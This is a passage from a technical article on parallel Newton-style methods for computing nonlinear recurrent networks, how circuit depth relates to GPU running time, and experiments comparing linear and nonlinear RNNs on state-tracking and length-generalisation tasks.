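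The exponent matters because the method can only check whether each guess follows from the one before. Suppose $g_1$ is off by $10^{-16}$ and every later guess satisfies $g_t = f(g_{t-1}, x_t)$ exactly. Every equation then holds to within $10^{-16}$. If errors double at each step, the guesses are still off by about 1 after 53 steps, but if errors shrink, every later guess is at least as accurate as the first.

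The theorem makes this precise. Assume that for any $k$ steps in a row and any guesses, the product of the Jacobians has norm between $b e^{\lambda k}$ and $a e^{\lambda k}$, for constants $b \le 1 \le a$. Let $\sqrt\mu$ be the smallest factor by which the linearised equations can shrink an error in the states when they turn it into a mismatch between neighbouring guesses. Then, for $\lambda \neq 0$,

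$$\frac1a \cdot \frac{e^\lambda - 1}{e^{\lambda n} - 1} \;\le\; \sqrt\mu \;\le\; \min\left(\frac{1}{b\,e^{\lambda(n-1)}},\, 1\right).$$

If $\lambda$ is negative, $\sqrt\mu$ stays above $(1 - e^\lambda)/a$ for any input length $n$, but if $\lambda$ is positive, $\sqrt\mu$ shrinks exponentially with $n$. In the experiments, the number of iterations was roughly proportional to $\ln(1/\mu)$, so it should level off for a predictable network (negative $\lambda$) and grow in proportion to $n$ for an unpredictable one (positive $\lambda$).

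The often quoted running time of $O(\log^2 n)$ comes from $O(\log n)$ iterations, each with a scan of depth $O(\log n)$, and counts each arithmetic operation as one step. The proof requires $\lambda < 0$, a constant $a$ that doesn't grow with $n$, and a first guess whose total mismatch is at most polynomial in $n$. The proof is also for a modified algorithm, which starts with gradient descent and switches to Newton's method close to the solution. For Newton's method alone, the general bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with $n$, in which case the method is only guaranteed to converge in $O(n)$ iterations. Gonzalez and colleagues can remove this factor if every step shrinks differences by more than a factor of three. The slopes in the worked example are between 0.375 and 0.5 in size, so it doesn't meet this condition, but it still converges quickly.

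The experiments fit the theory well. For random networks with 100 units and 1,000 steps, the number of iterations rose sharply where $\lambda$ crossed zero. On an H100 GPU, DEER was about ten times faster than the sequential loop for predictable networks and 10 to 100 times slower for unpredictable ones. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, DEER needed the full 30,000 iterations for 30,000 steps. It needed only three for an observer, a model that estimates the same system's state and keeps correcting the estimate with measurements.

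For chaotic networks, a converged parallel answer can still differ from the sequential one. In one run of 1,000 steps, the mismatch was zero to 64-bit accuracy, but the states visibly diverged from the sequential ones after about 300 steps. The sequential states aren't reliable either, because their rounding errors grow in the same way.

### ParaRNN

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) used the method to train nonlinear language models with up to seven billion parameters. It changed the network so that the true Jacobian takes little computation, instead of approximating the Jacobian. In its version of the GRU, the recurrent weight matrices are diagonal, so the Jacobian is diagonal too. In its version of the LSTM, each memory value interacts only with its own output value, so the Jacobian has $2 \times 2$ blocks along its diagonal. Each entry or pair of entries in the state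 is then a separate small recurrence, and feed-forward layers between the recurrent layers mix them.

They also limited the size of the recurrent weights to 0.5, which limits the slopes. With these restrictions, three Newton iterations were enough throughout training at every length they tested. They note that this may not hold for other designs.

Their largest reported speedup, 665 times, is over a naive loop that applies the same network one token at a time. A comparison with Mamba is a better test of whether the networks are practical. On an A100 GPU with 512 tokens, the recurrent part of the GRU ran 2.6 times faster than Mamba's, and the LSTM's ran 1.5 times faster. For complete models with seven billion parameters, a training step took 613 milliseconds for the GRU, 715 for the LSTM and 520 for a transformer.

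The table gives each trained model's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. ParaGRU and ParaLSTM are the two modified networks.

| Parameters | Transformer | Mamba2 | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 million | 17.00 | 16.49 | 18.56 | 18.40 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 12.26 | 13.20 | 13.11 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.13 | 10.92 | 10.87 |
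| 7 billion | 9.55 | 8.62 | 9.19 | 9.16 |

The nonlinear networks overtake the transformer at 2.9 billion parameters, but Mamba2 is better at every size. These results show that nonlinear RNNs can be trained at this scale, but not that a nonlinear state improves language modelling.

Two papers from autumn 2026 adapt the method to larger states. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) divides the sequence into chunks, runs Newton iterations within each chunk and passes the state from one chunk to the next sequentially. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, a million tokens would require 1,000 sequential handovers, so the depth isn't polylogarithmic, but no chunk can need more than 1,000 iterations. *ParaTTT* (2026) treats networks whose state is the weights of a small neural network that learns as the tokens arrive. A Jacobian for such a state would be enormous, so the method avoids it by holding the gradients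 fixed during each iteration, which makes the recurrence for the weights linear. *ParaTTT* notes that M²RNN, a 2026 network with a matrix as its state, still runs sequentially.

### Why the method must be slow on $R$

One Newton iteration evaluates $f$ and its slopes at all positions at once and then runs a scan. A circuit of polylogarithmic depth and polynomial size can compute this, as long as numbers are rounded to polynomially many bits. Such a circuit can also compute polylogarithmically many iterations in a row. If NC differs from P, no such circuit can approximate the output of $R$, the network that solves a P-complete problem, to within 0.4 on every input. So for every $k$, Newton's method would need more than $\log^k n$ iterations on some inputs to $R$. The same is true of ELK and of any other variant whose iterations such circuits can compute.

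The cause is the way $R$ stores its stacks. Each pop multiplies both the stack's value and any error in it by 4, so after 30 pops, an error of $10^{-18}$ has grown to more than 1. The Lyapunov exponent alone doesn't show this, because every pop undoes an earlier push, which divided errors by 4. The average growth over a whole computation that starts with empty stacks therefore needn't be positive. But if the network pops $m$ symbols in a row, the constant $a$ in the theorem has to be at least about $4^m$, and the guarantee becomes useless.

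Growth alone wouldn't slow the method down in exact arithmetic. For example, a linear RNN that multiplies its state by 4 at every step takes only one iteration. But in $R$, the digits that reach the top of the stack determine what the network does next. A guess that is wrong in a deep digit will eventually lead to the wrong operation, and from then on the method draws its lines for a different computation.

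If NC differs from P, any recurrent network that solves a P-complete problem, with states that stay within fixed limits and a final output of 0 or 1, must magnify some errors by more than any fixed power of the input length $n$, however it encodes the problem. Suppose such a network never magnified an error by more than $n^c$ over any stretch of the input. If we rounded its state to within $n^{-(c+2)}$ after every step, each rounding error would change the final state by at most $n^{-2}$, and all $n$ of them together by at most $1/n$, which is too little to change the answer. The rounded network would have log precision, so the problem would be in L and therefore in NC, which would make NC equal to P.

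Slow convergence isn't evidence that a network needs a deep circuit. The tent map, for example, doubles every error, which makes convergence slow, but it has very shallow circuits.

Log-precision networks have circuits of depth $O(\log^2 n)$, but these circuits need impractically large tables. A Newton iteration stores only about $nd^2$ numbers, or $nd$ if the Jacobians are diagonal, so it can run on real hardware.

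### What predictability costs

The conditions of the theorem also limit what a network can remember. They apply to all guesses, including real runs of the network from two different starting states. After $k$ steps, such runs differ by at most $a e^{\lambda k}$ times their original distance. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = -0.1$, for example, the distance shrinks to about two billionths of its original size in 200 steps. One could then replace Newton's method with the shortcut used for the network with a clearing token, starting 200 tokens before each position.

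Newton's method has a clear advantage if the network forgets slowly. With $\lambda = -0.001$, the same accuracy requires starting 20,000 tokens earlier, but $\ln(1/\mu)$ is at most about 14. Still, a network that meets the conditions with fixed constants can't track parity on long inputs, because the first bit eventually has almost no effect on the state.

A network can remember more if it only has to be predictable on the states it visits. Gonzalez and colleagues tested a system that moves randomly in a landscape with two valleys. Errors shrink inside each valley and grow on the ridge between them. The Lyapunov exponent was slightly negative, at −0.0145, and computing 10,000 steps in parallel took at most about 35 iterations. A system like this can store a bit for a long time, because the valley it is in can represent the bit's value.

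But predictability along the true path doesn't guarantee fast convergence. Consider a parity network that first rounds its state, mapping everything below 1/4 to 0 and everything above 3/4 to 1, with a straight ramp in between, and then combines the result with the next bit by XOR. Its true states are always 0 or 1, where the slope is zero, so errors disappear immediately. Now run Newton's method on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, starting again from the guesses $f(0, x_t)$:

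$$1000 \to 1100 \to 1110 \to 1111.$$

All the slopes are zero, so each iteration carries a correction forward by only one position. An input of length $n$ that starts with 1 and continues with zeros takes $n - 1$ iterations. The theorem doesn't apply because the ramp's slope has magnitude 2, and the true state and a wrong guess lie on opposite sides of the ramp. A tournament needs only $\log_2 n$ layers.

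The same conflict arises in ParaRNN. Danieli and colleagues report that a single layer of their GRU solves parity perfectly, while Mamba2 and a transformer do little better than guessing. A one-number state can switch between two values each time a 1 arrives only if the update has an average slope of −1 between them. With the usual gate functions, the limit of 0.5 on the recurrent weights keeps every slope of this GRU above −1, so on a long run of ones the state would settle to one value instead of alternating. The perfect score must therefore come from a looser limit than the one for the language models, or from fairly short inputs.

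A network can keep long memories and still converge quickly if it is nearly linear. Gonzalez and colleagues prove that fast convergence begins once the mismatch is below $2\mu/L$, where $L$ measures how quickly the slopes change with the state. For a linear network, $L$ is zero, and the method converges in one iteration even if the network never forgets anything. One example is a linear RNN that records parity in the sign of its state.

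They also point out that each Newton iteration resembles a layer of a linear RNN, with matrices that depend on the layer below. A stack of $O(\log n)$ such layers can therefore imitate a predictable nonlinear RNN to a fixed accuracy. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, and the seven-billion-parameter Mamba2 model in the ParaRNN comparison has 64 layers. Ignoring constant factors, a linear model of ordinary depth may have enough layers to imitate a predictable nonlinear one.

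## How does circuit depth relate to running time on real hardware?

Merrill and colleagues write that "an appropriate hardware implementation" can run circuits of logarithmic depth in time proportional to their depth. At current context lengths, $\log_2 n$ is 16 to 20, so on such hardware a circuit of depth $\log_2^2 n$ (256 to 400) would take 16 to 20 times as long as one of depth $\log_2 n$. GPUs, which run most language models, are not hardware of this kind, and the deeper of two algorithms is often faster on them.

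The hardware Merrill and colleagues have in mind would need a processor for every gate in the widest layer of the circuit. Each result would have to take the same time to reach the next gate, whatever the distance. No gate could wait for data from memory, and all the processors would have to finish a layer together without spending time on coordination. The comparison also treats the constant factors in the two depths as equal.

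Moving data takes time even in fairly abstract models. In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs consider $p$ processors that reach memory through a network with about $\log_2 p$ layers of switches. One step of an ideal machine with $p$ processors can then take about $\log_2 p$ steps. If $p$ is close to $n$, an algorithm with $\log_2 n$ ideal steps can take about $\log_2^2 n$ real ones, a slowdown of 16 to 20 times for $n$ between $2^{16}$ and $2^{20}$. The processors can hide this delay by working on about $\log_2 p$ tasks each, but only if the algorithm has about $\log_2 p$ times as many parallel tasks as there are processors.

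### Work and Brent's bound

The work $W$ of an algorithm is the total number of operations it performs, which for a circuit is the number of gates. Blelloch and Maggs consider work the most important measure of cost in general, because the price of a computation is roughly proportional to the number of processors times the time they run. They call $W/D$, where $D$ is the depth, the parallelism of the algorithm. It is roughly the number of processors the algorithm can keep busy.

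With $p$ processors, one can run a circuit layer by layer. A layer of $l$ gates takes $l/p$ steps, rounded up, which is at most $l/p + 1$. Adding this up over all $D$ layers gives Brent's theorem, which says that the running time is at most

$$\frac{W}{p} + D.$$

For example, a tournament that adds 16 numbers has layers of 8, 4, 2 and 1 additions. Four processors need two steps for the first layer and one for each of the others. That makes five steps, and the bound is $15/4 + 4 = 7.75$. Kuhn's *Algorithm Theory* gives the slightly sharper bound $(W-D)/p + D$. No schedule can take fewer than $W/p$ steps or fewer than $D$, so going layer by layer takes at most twice as long as the best schedule.

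Depth therefore determines the running time only if $W/p$ is small compared with $D$. For example, a linear RNN with diagonal matrices, a state of 1,000 numbers and an input of a million tokens needs about three billion operations to compute its final state, because each merge takes three operations per entry of the state. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) reports that an NVIDIA H100 GPU has 132 processing units, each of which can usually run up to 1,024 threads at once. If we generously count every thread as a processor, $p$ is 135,168 and $W/p$ is about 22,200. With a depth of 20, the total is about 22,220 steps. Raising the depth to 400 increases the total by less than 2%, to about 22,600.

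This comparison assumes that the deeper circuit does the same amount of work. The known circuits of depth $O(\log^2 n)$ for log-precision nonlinear RNNs do far more work. An earlier example with an 80-bit machine state needed a table of $2^{80}$ entries. Filling it would take these processors about $9 \times 10^{18}$ steps, while the network makes a million updates.

### When the shallow algorithm is slower

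A parallel scan can also require too much arithmetic. Suppose each token determines a full $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix, which a linear RNN multiplies by its state. This takes about two million operations per token, in one layer of multiplications and ten layers of additions. Merging two steps means multiplying two matrices, which has the same depth but takes about two billion operations. In general, a step takes about $d^2$ multiplications and a merge about $d^3$, so for $d = 1{,}000$ the scan does about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as running the steps in order.

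For a million tokens, ignoring the added vectors, the totals are as follows.

| | One token at a time | Tournament of merges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | $2 \times 10^{12}$ | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Depth | 11 million | 220 |
| Steps on 135,168 processors | at most 26 million | at least 14.8 billion |

The tournament is 50,000 times shallower but takes over 500 times as long. It would need about 180 million processors to match the other method's speed. A real GPU narrows the gap considerably because it has special units for multiplying matrices by matrices. Both methods also have to read the same matrices from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

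Memory is another obstacle. Terzić, Menet and colleagues point out in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) that a dense scan needs memory proportional to $nd^2$, where $n is the sequence length and $d$ is the state dimension. At 16 bits per number, a million 1,000 × 1,000 matrices take up two terabytes, while an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory.

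### Structured matrices and chunks

Practical linear RNNs avoid this overhead by restricting their matrices. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) notes that merging two diagonal matrices takes only about $d$ operations. Terzić and colleagues designed the permutation-diagonal matrices so that merging two of them takes about as few operations, with one look-up and one multiplication per column.

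DeltaNet's matrices are harder to merge, because the product of $c$ of them is the identity matrix minus a sum of up to $c$ outer products. Storing a merged block therefore takes up to two more vectors for each token, and after about $d/2$ tokens it takes as much space as a full matrix.

Designers deal with this by dividing the sequence into chunks. Within a chunk, the GPU works out how each token affects all the later ones, and the network then passes its state to the next chunk. The work within a chunk is proportional to the square of its length, so with chunks of length $c$ the total grows as $nc$ instead of $n^2$. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that chunks also turn most of the computation into matrix products, which GPUs have special units to compute.

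The chunked method is deeper than a scan. With 65,536 tokens and chunks of 256, the state passes through 256 chunks in order, while a scan would take 16 rounds. At this length, 256 happens to equal $\log_2^2 n$, the depth that Merrill and colleagues treat as a serious loss. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba2, compares methods for computing the same recurrence. The chunked one has linear work but some sequential steps, and two of the methods with logarithmic depth do more work by a factor of $\log n$. A scan has both logarithmic depth and linear work, but it uses the matrix units less.

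Dividing the sequence also suits a machine that has fewer processors than there are tokens. Kaul (2020), in *Linear Dynamical Systems as a Core Computational Primitive*, gives the parallel running time of a diagonal recurrence as proportional to

$$d\left(\frac{n}{p} + \log p\right).$$

Each of $p$ processors can merge its own $n/p$ steps in order, and the processors then combine their $p$ results in a scan. With a million tokens and 1,000 processors, each entry of the state takes about 1,000 sequential steps and ten rounds of the scan, so the logarithmic part is about 1% of the total.

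### What a GPU does between steps

In the dense example, the sequential network has a parallelism of about 180,000, so a single sequence could in theory keep all 135,168 processors busy. Real recurrent networks come nowhere near this, because a GPU spends much of its time on things that aren't included in circuit depth.

Reading weights from memory adds to running time. The recurrent matrices of an LSTM with 768 hidden units take up 4.7 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. An H100 reads its main memory at up to three terabytes per second, so loading these weights takes about 1.6 microseconds. Loading them at every step would take 1.6 seconds for a million tokens, not counting arithmetic. Pöppel and colleagues put the speed of the chip's fast memory at about 33 terabytes per second, which would reduce the loading time to 0.14 seconds.

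Each of the 132 units has only 256 kilobytes of fast memory and 256 kilobytes of registers, so the weights have to be spread over many units. Each unit computes one part of the new state and needs the other parts before it can start on the next token, so all the units have to synchronise after every token and exchange results through main memory.

Starting a GPU program, called a kernel, also takes time, and the fast memory keeps its contents only while one kernel is running. A simple LSTM implementation starts two kernels per token, one for the matrix product and one for the nonlinear functions. For a million tokens, that is two million starts, with the weights reloaded each time. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that these overheads often limit recurrent networks more than the chip's peak arithmetic speed does.

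Fusing an algorithm's operations into one kernel can save a lot of time without changing the algorithm's depth. *Fast and Precise Learned Charged-Particle Trajectory Regression at the Large Hadron Collider* (2026) gives an example with particle tracks, which have 13 measurements on average and at most 20, while standard kernels target sequences of thousands of elements. Kernels fused for short tracks increased the number of tracks processed per second on an H100 by a factor of 6.1 for a simplified GRU, 6.6 for a transformer and 3.6 for Mamba2. Danieli and colleagues also found that their parallel Newton method ran faster as a single fused kernel than in ordinary PyTorch.

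### How fast sequential networks run

FlashRNN's fused kernels for nonlinear RNNs still process one token at a time, but they keep the weights on the chip for the whole sequence. Pöppel and colleagues report speedups of up to 50 times over a plain PyTorch loop, which is a weak baseline. In a test on an H100 with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a state of 768 fully connected units, NVIDIA's LSTM software was about three times faster than the fused FlashRNN kernel.

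FlashRNN can also split the state into independent blocks, called heads. With 12 heads of 64 units, each head's weights take 32 kilobytes and fit on one processing unit. Pöppel and colleagues trained language models with about 165 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, using eight GPUs and sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Hours on A100s | Hours on H100s | Perplexity (H100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
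| Transformer | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.9 |
| LSTM, FlashRNN, 12 heads | 7.8 | 5.9 | 22.2 |
| LSTM, FlashRNN, one head | 15.4 | 9.9 | 22.1 |
| LSTM, NVIDIA, one head | 6.6 | 4.5 | 25.8 |

The LSTM with 12 heads took 24% longer than the transformer on the older A100s and twice as long on the H100s, so the paper's summary of "roughly 25 %" fits only the A100s. If time were proportional to depth, the LSTM would be about 100 times slower, because it takes 1,024 sequential steps against the transformer's ten parallel rounds. Each GPU worked on 32 or 64 sequences at once, and much of the computation in both models lies outside the recurrence or the attention. The LSTM also had worse perplexity.

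The newer chip helped the transformer more than the LSTM, which fits Brent's bound, because more processors reduce $W/p$ but not $D$. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because on the H100s Pöppel and colleagues had to split each batch in two to fit it into memory, so the LSTM went through its sequential loop twice as often.

Mishra and colleagues measured the training speed of larger models on eight H100s. The models have seven billion parameters, about one billion of them active for each token. A GRU trained on 12.8 billion tokens per day with sequences of 1,024 tokens, and on 7.6 billion with sequences of 16,384. M²RNN, whose state is a matrix, slowed from 13.8 billion to 4.6 billion. The slowdown probably comes from memory limits, which leave room for fewer sequences when each is longer. If the number of sequences processed in parallel stayed fixed, a sequential network would process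 tokens at about the same rate at any length. FlashRNN's fused kernels ran out of memory at 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, depending on the version.

*M²RNN* compares a transformer with a 40-layer hybrid model in which five layers use attention, one is a nonlinear M²RNN layer, and the rest are Mamba2. The nonlinear layer must process the tokens in order, so the hybrid needs many more sequential steps than the transformer. The hybrid still trained 2.6 times faster on eight H100s with sequences of 128 thousand tokens. The transformer compares all pairs of tokens in every layer, so its work grows with the square of the sequence length, and at this length the extra work takes more time than the hybrid's extra sequential steps.

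Without its nonlinear layer, the hybrid was 36% faster at 128 thousand tokens, but only about 1% faster at 4 thousand. At the longer length, each GPU held one eighth of the sequence and, in the nonlinear layer, had to wait for the previous GPU to send the state. Mishra and colleagues tested one batch at a time, so the waiting GPUs sat idle. With several batches in progress, they could have worked on another one.

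When a network makes its updates one after another, the time per update matters a great deal. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) proposes running more of each update's operations in parallel while keeping the total work the same. For a million tokens, saving one microsecond per update saves one second per pass, though depth still grows in proportion to $n$.

### Training, reading a prompt and generating text

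During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a parallel method can work on all positions at once. The training data also contains many independent sequences. Processing $B$ of them together multiplies the work by $B$ but leaves the depth unchanged, so a deep network can still keep a GPU busy if there is enough memory for a large batch.

Depth matters most when a model reads a prompt, because the model again has all the tokens in advance and the user is waiting for this particular prompt to be processed. In the LSTM example, loading the weights from main memory at every step takes 1.6 seconds for a million tokens, and processing other users' prompts at the same time doesn't shorten that. A linear RNN can instead divide the prompt among many processors.

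Generation is sequential for every architecture, because the model needs each token to compute the next. A transformer that generates 4,096 tokens one at a time makes 4,096 passes through its layers, just as a nonlinear RNN does. The RNN has an advantage, since its state stays the same size while the transformer attends to more tokens at each step.

Mishra and colleagues measured generation speed with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an output of 4,096 tokens. Dividing their total speeds by the number of sequences gives the speed each user sees.

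| Sequences at once | M²RNN, tokens per second | Per sequence | Transformer, tokens per second | Per sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 539 | 539 | 372 | 372 |
| 4 | 1,417 | 354 | 910 | 228 |
| 16 | 3,586 | 224 | 1,569 | 98 |
| 32 | 4,847 | 151 | 1,815 | 57 |

M²RNN produces nine times as many tokens per second when it writes 32 sequences at once instead of one, but each sequence takes longer. At these rates, a 4,096-token sequence takes 7.6 seconds alone and 27 seconds in a batch of 32. In principle, a large enough machine could process the extra sequences without slowing any of them down, but it still couldn't finish any sequence sooner than that sequence's chain of steps allows. Systems that need quick responses therefore concentrate on reducing the overhead between steps, while those that need high throughput use large batches.

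## Does the separation matter for trained networks?

A nonlinear recurrence is computed one step at a time, so it is worth using only if it lets a trained network do something that a more parallel network can't. Merrill and colleagues tested whether it does by training five small models on problems from their proofs. The models were a nonlinear RNN, DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and a transformer, each with two layers and 256-dimensional vectors.

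### Graphs and matrix products

The first task was sorted graph connectivity, the L-complete problem that a nonlinear RNN can solve in one pass. The second was to multiply a sequence of $3 \times 3$ matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. For each task, the training set had 70,000 examples of sizes 1 to 100, measured in nodes or matrices. Three test sets of 10,000 examples each covered sizes 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300. Training stopped after 60,000 steps, or earlier if a model got everything right at the training sizes in three consecutive evaluations.

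The matrix task had two versions. In one, all arithmetic was modulo a fixed prime, and the model predicted one entry of the running product after each matrix. In the other, the model read the whole sequence and then predicted whether the top-left entry of the integer product was zero.

| Task | Sizes 1 to 100 | Sizes 101 to 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| graph connectivity | all five models accurate | nonlinear RNN near-perfect, the other four much worse |
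| products modulo a prime | nonlinear RNN, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet near-perfect, Mamba and transformer poor | the first three somewhat worse, Mamba and transformer still poor |
| integer products | nonlinear RNN, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet near-perfect, Mamba clearly lower | the first three still near-perfect, Mamba better than before but well below them, transformer much worse |

This is roughly the ranking the theory suggests. Only nonlinear RNNs do well on the graph task when the graphs are larger than those in training. The paper's introduction makes this claim without the size condition, but all five models learned the task at the training sizes, so the experiment measures how well they generalise to longer inputs.

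### The test graphs are easier than the theorem's

The graph results don't show that the nonlinear RNN used its extra expressive power, because the test graphs have a simple structure that Merrill and colleagues don't discuss. The generating program divides the nodes $0, \dots, n$ into two groups and links the nodes of each group in increasing order. This gives two separate paths, and the task is to decide whether 0 and $n$ are on the same one.

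For example, the groups {0, 1, 4} and {2, 3} give the edges (0,1), (1,4) and (2,3). Nodes $i$ and $i+1$ are in the same group exactly when there is an edge from $i$ to $i+1$. Here the edges from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 are missing, so the group changes twice between 0 and 4, and these two nodes are on the same path. In general, the first and last nodes are on the same path exactly when the number of missing edges between consecutive nodes is even.

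The test is therefore a parity problem, and parity is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. The assumption $\mathrm{PNC}^1 \neq \mathrm{L}$ implies that linear RNNs fail on some graphs, but it gives no reason to expect them to fail on the graphs in this test.

Merrill and colleagues also prove a limit on linear RNNs that doesn't depend on a conjecture. When the graph has no edges, the answer is yes only if the source $s$ equals the target $t$. A table of the answers, with a row for each $s$ and a column for each $t$, then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rank grows with the number of nodes, but a single linear layer can only produce tables of fixed rank. This argument holds only if the layer must output exactly 1 or 0. If a positive output counts as yes, a linear layer can compute $1 - (s-t)^2$, which is positive only when $s = t$. The models in the experiment also had two layers, so this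 limit doesn't explain their results either.

The matrix tests differ from the $\mathrm{PNC}^1$-complete problem too. Modulo a prime, only finitely many products are possible (11,232 invertible ones modulo 3), so a finite automaton can track the product and the task is in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. In the integer version, the task is to decide whether an entry is zero, not whether it is positive. After 300 matrices, an entry can be as large as $3^{299}$, which takes 474 bits, but a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 bits of precision. The successful networks therefore probably learned something other than exact multiplication. They certainly didn't learn the constructions in the proofs, which have four layers.

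### Representing a solution and learning it

Even a perfectly designed test of this kind couldn't confirm or refute the separation, because the separation concerns all input lengths. A linear RNN that was right on every graph with 300 nodes might fail at 3,000. If it failed at 300, better weights might still exist that training didn't find. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough network can store all the answers. A linear RNN together with a proof that it solves the graph problem at every length would refute $\mathrm{PNC}^1 \neq \mathrm{L}$.

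A network can represent a solution if some setting of its weights gives the right answer on every input. It learns the solution if training finds such a setting. Weights that work at every size and weights that work only up to size 100 both fit training examples of size 1 to 100, so which kind the network ends up with depends on the training procedure.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this gap can be. It compares a seven-layer transformer with a looped transformer on the task of tracking five coloured balls through a series of swaps. The looped transformer applies a single layer once per swap, so its number of sequential steps grows with the length of the problem. Both models were trained on 2 to 10 swaps.

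| Swaps | Looped transformer | Seven-layer transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–10 | 100% | 100% |
| 11–19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 40–80 | 0.1% | near 0% |

The looped model generalises further, but it fails on inputs only slightly longer, even though it still takes one step per swap. Small changes to the input had an even greater effect. Adding standard positional encodings reduced the looped model's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%, and also writing each swap as several tokens reduced it to 0.3%. In both cases, accuracy at the training lengths stayed at 100% and the number of steps did not change.

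### Other comparisons of linear and nonlinear recurrence

Mishra and colleagues found a similar advantage for nonlinear networks on an easier problem, tracking the order of three objects. They trained on sequences of 128 tokens and tested on up to 512. A GRU and M²RNN stayed at 99.5% accuracy or higher. Gated DeltaProduct, a linear design that multiplies two DeltaNet-style matrices per token, was nearly perfect up to 256 tokens and then got worse, while Gated DeltaNet didn't learn the task at all. But this problem is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, and Gated DeltaProduct can represent a solution, so it failed on long sequences because it didn't learn that solution.

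*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that linear networks can generalise to long inputs. Howe trained linear RNNs on 32-token sequences to follow one of five objects as tokens rearrange them, which is an $\mathrm{NC}^1$-complete problem. The usual update is $h_t = A(x_t)h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$, and Howe made each matrix $A(x_t)$ a product of reflections $I - 2uu^\top$. With this update, the typical network was perfect at token 32 but at chance level, 20%, by token 512. Without the added term $b(x_t)$, it was still perfect at token 512.

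Removing a term can't increase what a network can represent, so the collapse must come from training. Howe checked this by building an exact solution by hand, setting the added term to zero and continuing training. The term grew, and accuracy at token 512 fell to 23%. In networks trained normally, setting the term to zero after training restored accuracy on long sequences in 18 of 20 runs across four tasks. Most of these networks had learned the right rule, but the added term kept them from applying it to long sequences. Networks that counted modulo 3 typically failed at token 512 even without the term. Removing the term also wouldn't suit language models, where it carries the content of the text.

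One limit in Howe's experiments did come from what the networks could represent. One of the tokens moves all five objects round in a cycle, which takes four reflections. Networks with three reflections per token reached only 27%, even at token 32. This limit applies at every input length and doesn't depend on a conjecture, so a small experiment can detect it, whereas no experiment can detect a separation between complexity classes in the same way.

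Nonlinear networks may also have an advantage unrelated to circuit depth. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that a linear RNN that keeps its states distinct can't correct errors in the directions that distinguish them. Suppose a linear network stores parity as 1 or −1 and updates it by multiplying by 1 or −1. The multiplication doesn't change the size of an error, so if each step adds an error of 0.002 toward zero, the state reaches zero after 500 steps. A nonlinear update can round the state back to 1 or −1 each time. The errors in Howe's networks were small enough to do no harm for 512 steps, but a network that corrects its errors doesn't have to be so precise.

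Better training can also help. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes the *unexplored states hypothesis*, that models fail on long inputs because these lead to states the models never encountered in training. Starting some training sequences from similar states lets the models generalise to long inputs without training on any.

Probabilistic problems may be a more practical reason to use a nonlinear state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a DeltaNet learned to track variables in records of Python sessions, while transformers failed. But if the code's effects are partly random, the model has to track probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, which is a nonlinear operation. A linear RNN could postpone the rescaling until the end, but its numbers might become too small to store. If they halved at each step,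 they would round to zero in 32-bit floating point after about 150 steps.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

None of these experiments needs a problem outside NC, but Liu and colleagues argue in "The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" that many important problems are outside it. They cite both complexity theory and results from trained models. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096.

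These results show that sequential steps can be a better use of a fixed budget, but not that the problems lie outside NC. Majority voting is also a weak form of parallel computation, because every vote repeats the same kind of short attempt. Liu and colleagues also compare school mathematics problems to evaluating arithmetic circuits, which is P-complete. But P-completeness depends on circuits of unlimited depth, and a typical school problem takes only a few steps.

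*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) uses the hypothesis to argue for recurrent architectures, suggesting that some capabilities may require serial computation. It concedes that current hardware is poorly suited to recurrent models.

### Writing out the steps

The usual reply is that a transformer can compute sequentially by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues agree, and list both chain of thought and recurrent networks among the methods that can solve inherently serial problems. The reply is therefore consistent with their hypothesis, but it removes one reason for building sequential steps into the architecture.

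Written steps are enough in principle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, where $T$ is polynomial in $n$. It can write one gate's value at a time, looking up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. For the circuit $g_1 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$, $g_2 = \text{NOT } x_3$, $g_3 = g_1 \text{ OR } g_2$ with input 1, 0, 1, it writes 0, 0 and 0, and the last token is the answer.

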